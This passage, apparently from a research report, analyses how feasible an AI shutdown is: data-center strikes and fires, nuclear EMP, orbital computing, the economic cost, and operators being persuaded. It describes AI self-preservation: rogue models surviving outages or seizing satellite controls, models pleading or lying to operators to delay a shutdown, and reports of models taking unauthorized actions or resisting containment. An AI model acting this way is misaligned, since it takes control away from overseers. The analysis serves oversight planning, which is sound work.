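The damaged sites took far longer. AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted on April 30, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. In September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). By then most customers were running elsewhere. AWS said these customers had restored backups or copied data that was still accessible (Haranas, 2026,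 *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

An AI's weights would probably fare like the customers' data, so a model with a copy and enough chips in another region could be running again in days.

### Two accidental fires

Ordinary fires have had similar results. On March 10, 2021, a fire in Strasbourg, France, destroyed one data center owned by the cloud company OVHcloud and part of another, taking about 3.6 million websites offline. The building had no single switch for its electricity, and cutting the power took about three hours. Customers with copies of their data in other cities could get back online, but others learned that their backups had been in the same building as the originals.

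In September 2025, a battery caught fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon while workers were moving equipment. The fire burned for about 22 hours and took down 709 government systems, fewer than a third of which were working two weeks later. It also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, stored in a system that officials said was too big to back up elsewhere. The weights of a trillion-parameter model are hundreds of times smaller, so their size would not prevent anyone from keeping a copy elsewhere.

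Accidents like these would be a problem for mutual sabotage because a government whose most important AI site caught fire might suspect a rival and retaliate before investigators found the faulty battery. Iran claimed responsibility for its drones, which left little doubt about the attacker, but a state that secretly damaged a training run would want to hide its role.

### Destruction compared with a power cut

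| | Cutting the power | Destroying the site |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds to hours with the operator's help; possibly two days if only the grid supply stops | Immediate for the machines hit, though the rest of a campus may keep running |
| Can people undo it? | Yes, by restoring power | No; rebuilding takes months or years |
| Weights at the site | Survive on the drives | May be lost |
| Weights elsewhere | Survive | Survive |
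| Evidence for investigators | Mostly survives, except working memory | Much of it may be lost |
| Danger to people | Small if responders cut off only one site | Staff, firefighters and neighbors; possibly a war |

Unlike a shutdown, destroying a data center prevents an unwilling owner from turning the machines back on. It would be most useful against a single large site that was still training its first dangerous model, in a country that refused to stop. No finished copy of the model would exist elsewhere, although the developer could still have checkpoints, the training software and people who knew how to use them.

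The advantage of destroying a data center mostly disappears once someone has copied the weights, although losing a big site would still weaken a system that needed hundreds of thousands of scarce chips.

Destroying a data center because of a false alarm would also do far more harm than cutting its power. If officials disconnect the wrong data center, they can reconnect it. The first phase of the UAE's planned AI campus, with a capacity of 1 gigawatt, is a $30 billion project. If a government destroyed such a site and then learned that the suspicious activity was harmless, it could not return the site to its owners or undo the deaths of any workers.

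Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest building AI data centers far from cities to reduce the danger to civilians. That would protect neighbors, but not staff or people who rely on services running there. It may also conflict with what governments want from these sites. The UAE campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

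### A nuclear pulse from space

If there are too many buildings to attack one by one, a government might look for a weapon that affects whole regions. In his RAND paper, which also covers a global internet shutdown, Vermeer left out conventional strikes because they would be hard to carry out worldwide, but he examined nuclear explosions in space. These produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates sudden high voltages in wires and can disrupt or destroy electronics on the ground.

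One explosion can affect more than a million square kilometers, but most of that area receives a weak pulse. Only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Iceland, would experience more than three-quarters of the maximum strength. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometers of land, so covering a tenth of it would require

15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions.

The high-altitude nuclear detonations could not all happen at the same time, because each one changes the upper atmosphere in a way that interferes with the next. The United States might have enough weapons to cover one nation's data centers, but a worldwide attack could take hundreds.

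Buildings would weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding, which many large data centers resemble, reduces its strength about tenfold. Concrete and masonry weaken it less. Modern electronics also have some protection against static electricity, which may help them survive. Vermeer thinks the overall damage cannot be predicted without setting off a real pulse.

The attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back, which would be hard to achieve. The pulse could cripple the electrical grid while an AI kept running in shielded buildings with their own generators. The AI might also recover from backups, and the attack would have damaged the computers and communications people needed to find it.

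Other nuclear powers would see warheads exploding overhead and their infrastructure failing. Unless the United States had warned them and convinced them of its reasons, this would look like the start of a nuclear war, and they might respond with their own weapons. Vermeer concludes that the pulse is viable only if the electronics are vulnerable, the weapons are available, the pulse harms the AI more than humanity, and other countries do not retaliate. He treats it as a last resort in the most extreme circumstances, but with so many conditions to meet, it may not be usable even then.

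### Bunkers and satellites

Attacks also encourage owners to build sites that are harder to attack. The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometer site. After Iran's strikes, Reuters' sources said the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering putting some of them underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains, with blast-resistant concrete, more backup power and missile defenses. G42, which is leading the project, said work was proceeding as planned, and Reuters could not determine how close the changes were to approval. Data centers already operate in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers in the United States, China and Europe.

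Dispersing data centers makes a foreign attack harder, but it also gives domestic responders more places to shut down. Hardening a data center does less to protect it from a power cut. A site inside a mountain still needs electricity, cooling and staff, so a government that controls the territory could stop it without breaking through the rock. A foreign government would find it much harder to stop.

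Companies are also planning data centers in orbit, where sunlight is plentiful and they don't have to wait for a grid connection. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. Google plans to launch two prototypes by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing.

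Large data centers in orbit are hard to cool. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A flat panel at 27°C radiates roughly 800 watts per square meter, counting both sides and ignoring any sunlight it absorbs. An eight-chip server drawing 10 kilowatts therefore needs about 12 square meters of panel, while a 100-megawatt data center would need around 125,000 square meters, or more than 17 soccer fields. Companies can divide the work among many satellites, but then no single strike would stop it.

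A utility can't cut power to a satellite, and a technician can't visit to unplug it. Its owner could send a shutdown command by radio, unless the AI had taken over the software that receives it. Blocking the satellite's contact with the ground would isolate the AI but leave it running, though satellites that relay data to one another may have many routes to the ground. Debris from shooting satellites down would endanger everything else in similar orbits. When China destroyed one of its own satellites in a 2007 test, it created more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track.

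An AI that ran only on satellites in low orbit would gradually lose its computers unless someone on the ground kept building and launching replacements. These satellites typically last about five years, and repairing them in orbit is rarely practical.

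## Economic dependence and the cost of a shutdown

An AI in an ordinary data center is much easier to reach than one in orbit, but its owner may not want to shut it down. Customers pay for the service and rely on it, and they tend to do both more over time.

### How dependence forms

Suppose an insurance company has 100 clerks who settle 5,000 claims a week. In the first year, an AI drafts decisions and the clerks check them. If the AI stops, the clerks go back to their old way of working and lose a little time. The company then lets the AI settle routine claims on its own and does not replace clerks who leave. By the third year, 20 clerks remain, enough for 1,000 claims a week. If the AI stops for four weeks, the backlog is

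(5,000 − 1,000) × 4 = 16,000 claims.

The company can't quickly undo this, because its former clerks have other jobs and new ones need training. It has probably also connected its payment system and repair garages directly to the AI, so the delay spreads to businesses that never bought an AI service.

People who stay in their jobs can lose skills too. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced an AI that points out suspicious growths. When doctors worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterward. The study was not a randomized trial, so other changes at the clinics may explain the drop.

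Links between systems are a separate problem because they let a failure in one spread to others. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly linked systems because nobody can foresee how failures will interact and there is too little slack to correct them. Jackson expects companies that add AI agents to such systems to have "normal AI accidents". Jackson is writing about AI that misbehaves, but the effects of a sudden shutdown would spread through the same links.

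A badly prepared shutdown could count as a loss of control under one broad definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose it through "sufficient AI disruption alone". If stopping an AI also stopped food deliveries, people would lose some control over their food supply even though they had regained control of the AI.

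Estimates of how widely organizations use AI vary with the question asked. In 2025 the consulting firm McKinsey found that 88% of the organizations it surveyed used AI in at least one part of their business, while the US Census Bureau found that only about 10% of American firms used it to produce goods or services. A 2026 Deloitte survey of companies already using AI found that almost a quarter made at least moderate use of agents, according to Jackson, but only a fifth had a mature system for governing them.

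US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI at the end of 2024, including 227 that could affect people's rights or safety. About 71% of American hospitals had predictive AI in their patient record systems that year. Many of those tools are small programs that would keep working if a company withdrew its chatbot. These figures don't measure how many organizations would have to stop work without AI.

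### Who would bear the loss

For the AI company, the most visible loss is revenue. Anthropic's was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of November 2. Spread over 92 days, that is

$17 billion ÷ 92 ≈ $185 million a day.

A year earlier, quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion, or about $15 million a day, so the cost of a one-day shutdown had risen about 12-fold. Anthropic also reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. Three days without revenue would have roughly doubled that loss if costs had stayed the same. The company has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and taking its models offline would not release it from all of them.

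The daily figure probably overstates the cost of a short shutdown, because subscribers have already paid for the month and customers can do some of their work later. It also overstates the cost of withdrawing one model if customers can use the company's other models. It may understate the cost of a long shutdown, because customers who leave for a rival may not come back.

Customers presumably get more from the service than they pay for it, and how much they lose in a shutdown depends on what else is available. If one company stops and a rival's model is nearly as good, its customers mainly lose the time it takes to switch, while the company may lose them for good. If every leading company stops at once, none loses business to a rival, but customers have no comparable model to switch to. An industry-wide shutdown could therefore be easier for each company to accept than stopping alone, but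 much harder on everyone else.

Shutting down an AI system, or failing to, can harm people who never paid for it. A patient whose hospital uses AI would be hurt by a careless shutdown, and might also be hurt if a dangerous system kept running. Most of that harm would not appear in the AI company's accounts, so a company that considers only its own gains and losses could shut the system down too late, or without warning the people who most need time to prepare.

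### Three outages

Accidental outages give some idea of what happens when a widely used computer service stops.

| Event | Duration | What failed | Estimated loss | How users coped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes to withdraw the faulty update; days for some customers to recover | 8.5 million Windows computers | $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft | Technicians repaired computers by hand; airlines canceled flights |
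| AWS, October 2025 | About 14.5 hours | A database, then the means of starting new servers | $500–650 million for US companies | Some used copies of their data in other regions |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, September 2026 | About half an hour to three and a half hours | Access to three competing AI services | No public estimate | Some switched to other tools or waited |

A faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security software company, made computers crash whenever they started. ChannelNews' *Fortune 500 Companies Lost Around A$8.21 Billion In CrowdStrike Outage* gives Microsoft's count of the affected devices. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the outage disrupted about one in four Fortune 500 companies and cost them an average of $43.6 million. The loss estimate comes from Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages.

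The same fault cost some companies far more than others. CIO Dive reported that the six large airlines were expected to lose more than $143 million each on average, and that Delta had struggled to resume operations while others recovered faster. Delta's chief executive put its loss at $500 million (Chapman, 2024, *Delta CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million*). Delta lost more partly because its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the changes.

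The update also affected hospitals. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. They examined nearly 1,100 online services and linked 239 of them to direct patient care. These measurements don't show whether any patients were harmed.

The AWS outage began with an error in a directory of network addresses, which a program updates automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one copy of this program was running slowly and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left no addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

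Engineers restored the addresses by hand in about two and a half hours. By then, the system that keeps track of AWS's servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts expired before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this problem, so engineers had to work out how to limit the load and restart parts of the system. Customers could not reliably start new servers until more than 11 hours after the addresses were back.

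Restarting a service can therefore take much longer than fixing the original fault. Servers that were already running were unaffected, so a rogue AI on one of them could have kept running throughout the outage, while the people trying to stop it would have had trouble starting servers of their own.

Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) reports the estimated losses for US companies and notes that the worst phase of the outage lasted about 2 hours and 36 minutes. That phase fell at night in the United States, which limited the damage. Zywave (2025) cites a Moody's analysis of more than 570 service providers, 38% of which were working again within five hours.

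The American economy produces roughly $85 billion of goods and services a day. The estimated losses were less than 1% of that for the AWS outage and about 6% for the CrowdStrike outage. Defenders of unplugging can fairly conclude that a rich country can afford to lose an important computer service for part of a day.

The outages most like an AI shutdown came on September 3, 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error blocked some users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool for 34 minutes, and that OpenAI later had more errors. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem for Claude's failures. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, had an outage at its Memphis computing center that also affected other companies using the site. No public information confirms that the three outages had a common cause.

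Such failures are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that it was unusual for all three services to go down at once. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* had recorded 22 ChatGPT incidents in the previous 12 months, averaging about an hour each. ChatGPT was therefore working about 99.7% of the time, and a customer could reasonably plan to use a rival during the rest. That plan failed on September 3 for anyone whose backup was one of the other two. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, notes that when an ordinary office system fails, people can carry on and enter their records later, whereas a team that has built its work around an AI has to leave part of that work undone.

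### What short outages cannot show

If the insurance company's AI fails for three hours, about 300 claims build up, and it can clear them that evening. If it fails for four weeks, 16,000 people are left waiting for money, some of them with a damaged roof or no car. Outages of a few hours mostly show the effects of postponing work, so they are poor evidence of what happens when customers run out of savings or a supplier goes bankrupt.

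A deliberate shutdown could last months, because the service would stay off until someone judged it safe to restart, whereas an accidental outage ends as soon as engineers can fix it. Companies would have to decide whether to hire people, buy another product or wait. Their engineers might also have to rebuild software without the AI they normally use to write it.

In other ways, a deliberate shutdown could be less harmful than the CrowdStrike outage, which customers had no chance to prepare for. Officials might be able to give a few hours' warning, choose a quiet time and leave hospitals connected.

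A longer, deliberate interruption happened on a small scale in Italy, where OpenAI blocked ChatGPT from March 31 to April 28, 2023, after the country's privacy regulator objected to how OpenAI handled personal data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for evading the block rose, so some of the recovery may have come from people who had regained access. Those tools would not help if the model itself were shut down. Few businesses had built much on ChatGPT by then, so the effect would probably be larger now.

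Hospitals can work without some of their normal computer systems for weeks. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, an article about the CrowdStrike failure, reports that when a cyberattack forces hospitals to use backup procedures, they rely on them for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of about $10 million. Patients may also suffer from delays, which the dollar figure does not include.

### Will companies give up revenue?

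Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to put revenue before stopping a dangerous AI, and Vermeer has similar doubts, but the companies' record in 2026 is more mixed.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Earlier that month, Axios reported that Anthropic had paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions. Both decisions probably cost money, and the companies made them while competing closely with each other.

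But OpenAI gave up only some weeks of possible sales from a new product. Its customers could keep using its existing models, and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Delaying a release also does not require turning off the model, so a company can keep running it for its own research and still get much of its value.

Axios reported on November 24 that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and these internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees wanted training to stop, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not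 make it safe.

The report is evidence that companies will leave a valuable model unsold for a time. It also supports Yudkowsky and Soares's worry, because the models that frightened staff were still running. Axios did not say how many employees held these views, and alarmed employees may be more willing to speak to reporters.

There are fewer examples of companies withdrawing an AI already in use. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later and finished in about 24 hours. The rollback was quick partly because the older version was ready and customers lost almost nothing. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models from foreign nationals in June 2026 probably cost more, but a government had ordered it.

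Companies in other industries do sometimes withdraw a profitable product. In 2004 the drug company Merck stopped selling Vioxx, a painkiller with sales of $2.5 billion a year, after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck had seen signs of a heart risk in another trial four years earlier. Microsoft acted faster in 2016, taking its chatbot Tay offline within a day when users got it to post racist messages, but Tay was a free experiment.

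So companies will sometimes give up revenue for safety. But none of these AI companies voluntarily stopped its main service without a replacement ready, and a dangerous model could require that. A shutdown costing $185 million a day would give executives a strong reason to ask for more evidence first.

### Keeping things running without the AI

A shutdown is easier to order if it will cause less disruption. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) argues that organizations need a plan because an AI kill switch could disrupt their daily work. They have to do most of the work to prepare while the AI still seems safe.

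**Older models.** If a company stopped its new model, it could send requests to an older, weaker one, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. It would need to keep the old weights, reserve enough chips to run them and test them on customers' current tasks. The results would often be worse. If a bank's new model catches 95 of every 100 fraudulent payments and the old one catches 80, switching would raise the misses from 5 to 20. The bank might accept that for a week and hire more investigators if the shutdown lasted longer.

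An older model is useless as a backup if it fails for the same reason as the new one. Both may run in the building that has lost power, or the dangerous model may have had access to the older one's software. Cornelißen recommends a backup that runs on different infrastructure and that staff have already tried and can switch to without rewriting their programs. A small model on a company's own computers is the most independent choice and is often good enough for summaries and routine coding, but it won't replace an agent that runs a complicated project by itself.

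**Manual procedures.** People can take over from the AI if they have paper forms, recent printed records and regular practice. Hospitals have these because their computers sometimes fail. The insurance company's 20 clerks could start with the most urgent claims, but even with practice they couldn't do the work of 100. A company that wants manual backup has to keep paying people whose work the AI could do more cheaply, and competitors without backup will have lower costs.

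The AI company could shut the model down in stages, stopping the least important uses first and giving hospitals or power companies more time. It would need to know what each customer uses the model for and be able to cut customers off separately. Utilities' lists of critical customers proved unreliable during the Texas freeze, and every AI customer would have a reason to call its own work critical. The delay also helps a rogue AI, especially if it is hiding in one of the accounts that stay on. Staging works best when the danger is growing slowly. It also helps when restarting a service, as when AWS's engineers had to limit new work before their systems could recover.

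**Continuity plans.** A continuity plan sets out who can order the switch to a backup, whom to call and which work comes first. Staff also need to be able to read the plan and contact each other if their normal systems fail. During the AWS outage, customers could not file technical support requests for almost three hours.

Insurance can pay for some of the losses, but it cannot keep a service running. Most of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage were uninsured (Gorelick, 2024). After the AWS outage, analysts at CyberCube estimated that 70,000 organizations had been disrupted and that insurers would pay between $38 million and $581 million (Risk & Insurance, *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M*, 2025). They expected most losses to fall near the lower figure (Recamara, *Amazon Web Services outage losses could reach $581M*). Many policies pay only after an outage has lasted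 several hours, and a policy written for technical faults might not cover a shutdown that a government orders. Small firms also have little power to demand better contracts from a large cloud provider (Coyer and Alafriz, *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks*, 2025).

Customers have little reason to buy an expensive backup for a service that works 99.7% of the time. Cornelißen thinks that a three-hour outage justifies spending an hour working out which tasks would really stop, but not rebuilding everything. That is sensible for accidental outages, but if an AI might have to stay off for a month, the public needs more protection than most customers would choose to pay for. Governments could require backups for critical services, as they already require hospitals to have backup power. Jackson argues that resilience can also give a company or a country a competitive advantage, because those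 that recover quickly from AI accidents keep more of the benefits. But a company may have to pay for its backup for years before an accident makes the expense worthwhile.

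## Persuasion of operators and public attachment to AI models

Even when a company can afford a shutdown, somebody has to carry it out. An AI might persuade the few people who control the switch not to use it, or many users might object so strongly that a company or government backs down. An AI with a reason to avoid shutdown could try to bring about either outcome, but users also grow attached to products that have no such aim.

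### The AI-box games

In the early 2000s, a common proposal for containing a dangerous AI was to keep it in a "box", a sealed computer that could communicate only by text. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI much smarter than people would persuade its keeper to release it. Some people answered that nothing an AI said could make them release it, so he offered to play the AI and try to persuade them.

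In March 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours with Nathan Russell, who played the gatekeeper. Russell would get $10 if he kept the AI in the box, but he let it out. David McFadzean also let the AI out in July, with $20 at stake. Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote down afterward, the AI player could not offer real money, and a release counted only if the gatekeeper made it knowingly and voluntarily. The gatekeeper could refuse for any reason or none but had to keep talking until the time was up.

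The players also agreed never to reveal what they had said. Yudkowsky wanted to stop critics from reading the winning argument and claiming that they would have resisted it. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the argument would work on a trained operator.

In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games, which he played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one, lost two and then stopped, because he disliked how he behaved when he started to lose. That makes three wins in five games. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Other people have played since, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one defeat. Gatekeepers who held out for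 two hours probably had less reason to write about it.

The games show that a person can feel certain of refusing and still give in to another human using only text. But they are a poor model of a shutdown. A gatekeeper can keep a boxed AI confined by doing nothing, but an operator has to act to stop a running one, so the AI only needs to make the operator hesitate. On the other hand, a real operator can leave the keyboard and ask a colleague, which the rules of the games forbade.

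### What persuasion experiments have measured

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 participants on 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. These percentages are gains over the models' usual effect, not the share of people who changed their minds. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less.

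The methods worked by getting the models to include more information, and where they made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. An operator would have little time during an incident to check a stream of confident technical claims.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, on whether people also act when an AI persuades them. Each participant chatted with a leading model for about seven minutes. The model argued for one of eight real petitions with some participants and discussed something neutral with a control group. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and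 19.7 in the other.

Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the effect on people's opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with the effect on the number of signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathized with the cause. An AI might therefore have the most success with an operator who already doubted the order to shut it down.

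The participants in these experiments were paid to have a conversation that turned out to be persuasive. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

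Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on the payment, the open conversation would have shifted the result by about 21 points and the hidden persuasion by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

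The hidden persuasion mostly failed because the chatbot lacked opportunities to attempt it. Even after the researchers added prompts that encouraged people to discuss economics, the chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the group. In a side test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar secret instructions. Their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later.

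An engineer who uses an AI to write code is in much the same position as the group with the hidden persuader. But if the engineer asks an agent that is behaving suspiciously to explain itself, that starts the kind of conversation in which AI is most persuasive.

### From a changed opinion to a refused order

Effects measured on petitions and survey answers are weak evidence of how often an operator would refuse an order to shut down a dangerous system. An operator who refused could lose their job and endanger other people, risks that someone signing a petition doesn't face. Operators also have training, colleagues and a manager who can give the order to someone else.

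One laboratory experiment comes closer, because participants could actually switch the machine off. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann and colleagues, 2018) describes how 85 people, nearly all students, each spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot. A voice over a loudspeaker then told them they could switch it off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot begged them not to and said it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection. Those who did switch the robot off waited about ten seconds before starting to do so if it had objected, and about five if it had not.

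Eight of the 14 people who left the robot on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will. But the participants had only been allowed to switch it off, not ordered to, and nothing bad would happen if they left it on. Even so, 70% of those who heard the robot's plea switched it off.

*Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) found that people who felt positive about robots were more likely to grant a robot's request not to be turned off. AI companies presumably employ many people who like AI, and they may be more likely to grant a similar request from a model.

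In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published conversations with LaMDA, an early chatbot that he believed was sentient. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), LaMDA had told him that being switched off "would be exactly like death for me". Google suspended him and continued its work. Lemoine's case suggests that a chatbot can persuade a technically trained insider that it is sentient without any plan to do so, and that one convinced employee may not be able to stop a company.

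Even without that kind of loyalty, an AI could persuade an operator to delay a shutdown by claiming that the alarm was false, that the logs came from a test, or that stopping now would corrupt a hospital's records. The operator would be acting in good faith and might never feel that they had refused an order. None of these experiments measured how often such persuasion would work on someone who knew the system well.

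### Two-person rules and rotation

Militaries use two-person rules to prevent one person from launching a nuclear weapon alone. Applying the same rule to an AI's off switch would make the AI harder to shut down, because it could stay on by persuading just one of the two people. Letting either person stop the system alone would be safer.

Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of talking any one person out of a necessary shutdown, which is about the share of people who left the pleading robot on. Suppose also that each person has a 5% chance of ordering a shutdown after a false alarm. If people decide independently, the results are as follows.

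| Who can order a shutdown | Chance the AI prevents a necessary one | Chance of a needless one |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 30% | 5% |
| Either of two people | 9% | 10% |
| Two people together | 51% | 0.3% |
| Any one of three people | 3% | 14% |
| Any two of three people | 22% | 0.7% |

Letting any two of three people order a shutdown is better in both respects than relying on one person. Where a needless stop does little harm, letting anyone press the switch makes more sense. Requiring two signatures is most useful for the opposite decisions, such as restarting the system or giving it more access.

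The percentages are invented, and independence is an optimistic assumption. If everyone on the shift sees the same false data, they may all make the same mistake, and adding people then helps very little. Yudkowsky suggested later games with a committee of gatekeepers, including one in which the AI could speak to each member in secret, but left them for others to try.

Rotating operators would keep any one person from spending months with the same AI. In the study by Velez and colleagues, average trust in the chatbot rose only slightly over the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The robot's plea worked after ten minutes, and whether the conversation had been friendly or businesslike made no significant difference to who left it on. Rotation would therefore do little against a sudden appeal. It would also bring in people who don't know how the system normally behaves,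 while an agent with saved notes would still have a record of what it told the previous shift.

A simpler protection is to keep whoever makes the decision from talking to the AI at all. That person could rely on a colleague's report and on measurements from equipment the AI cannot alter. The AI might still influence the decision through the colleague or the report, but only indirectly. OpenAI's rule of pausing suspicious activity by default also helps, because the activity is then paused if the person hesitates.

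### The retirement of GPT-4o

Public protest has already changed one company's plans for switching off a model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and many people came to like its warm and often flattering manner. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

Users protested on social media, some under the slogan "keep 4o". OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers regained access to the model. OpenAI later said that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

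On February 13, 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, as it had announced on January 29 (OpenAI, 2026). The company said that it had built the qualities people missed into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it wanted to concentrate on the models most people used. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits that blamed GPT-4o for users' delusions and suicides, but it did not mention safety in the announcement.

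The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted the model, since only paying users could choose it. If one user in twenty had a subscription, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.1% could be about 800,000 people, though the number on any one day would be lower.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on people who were making their own substitutes in the days before the model's retirement. OpenAI had left GPT-4o available to programmers, so users with some technical skill could keep talking to the model itself. If OpenAI had stopped it everywhere, they would have had to imitate it with a different model. If the weights had been public, devoted users could have kept running GPT-4o at home, even if a government had asked everyone to delete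 it.

The protest delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months but did not prevent it. The concession was easy for OpenAI to make, since it could run the old model beside the new one and the people asking for it were paying customers. Nobody claimed that GPT-4o was about to escape or attack anything, and OpenAI would have had a much stronger reason to refuse if the model had been that dangerous. The case is therefore weak evidence that protest could block an emergency shutdown. It is better evidence that protest can work quickly, because OpenAI changed its mind within a day. In an emergency, officials might be least sure of their case and least able to publish their evidence on the first day.

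### How many users form attachments

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The same year, Anthropic found that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were about emotional matters, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Both companies used software to classify conversations, which can miss people who care about a model without saying so. Attachment is presumably much more common in apps that sell companionship.

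Many more people suspect that a chatbot has some kind of inner life. In a 2024 University of Waterloo survey of 300 Americans, cited by TechSpot, 67% attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, and frequent users were more likely to do so. People who believe this may not object to a shutdown, but the belief gives them a possible moral reason to.

Users of companion apps have already seen their companions shut down or changed. When the app Soulmate closed in September 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed several dozen of its users. Some were indifferent, others grieved as they would for a person, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. Earlier that year, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from its chatbot, then restored it for existing customers after an outcry.

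People also respond socially to very simple machines. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, had 40 students sort screws for about two minutes while an industrial robot arm moved as if it were watching, then press a button to turn it off. When the motors all cut out at once, as they normally do, most students described the arm as having died. When the arm slowly folded in on itself before shutting off, most said it had gone to sleep.

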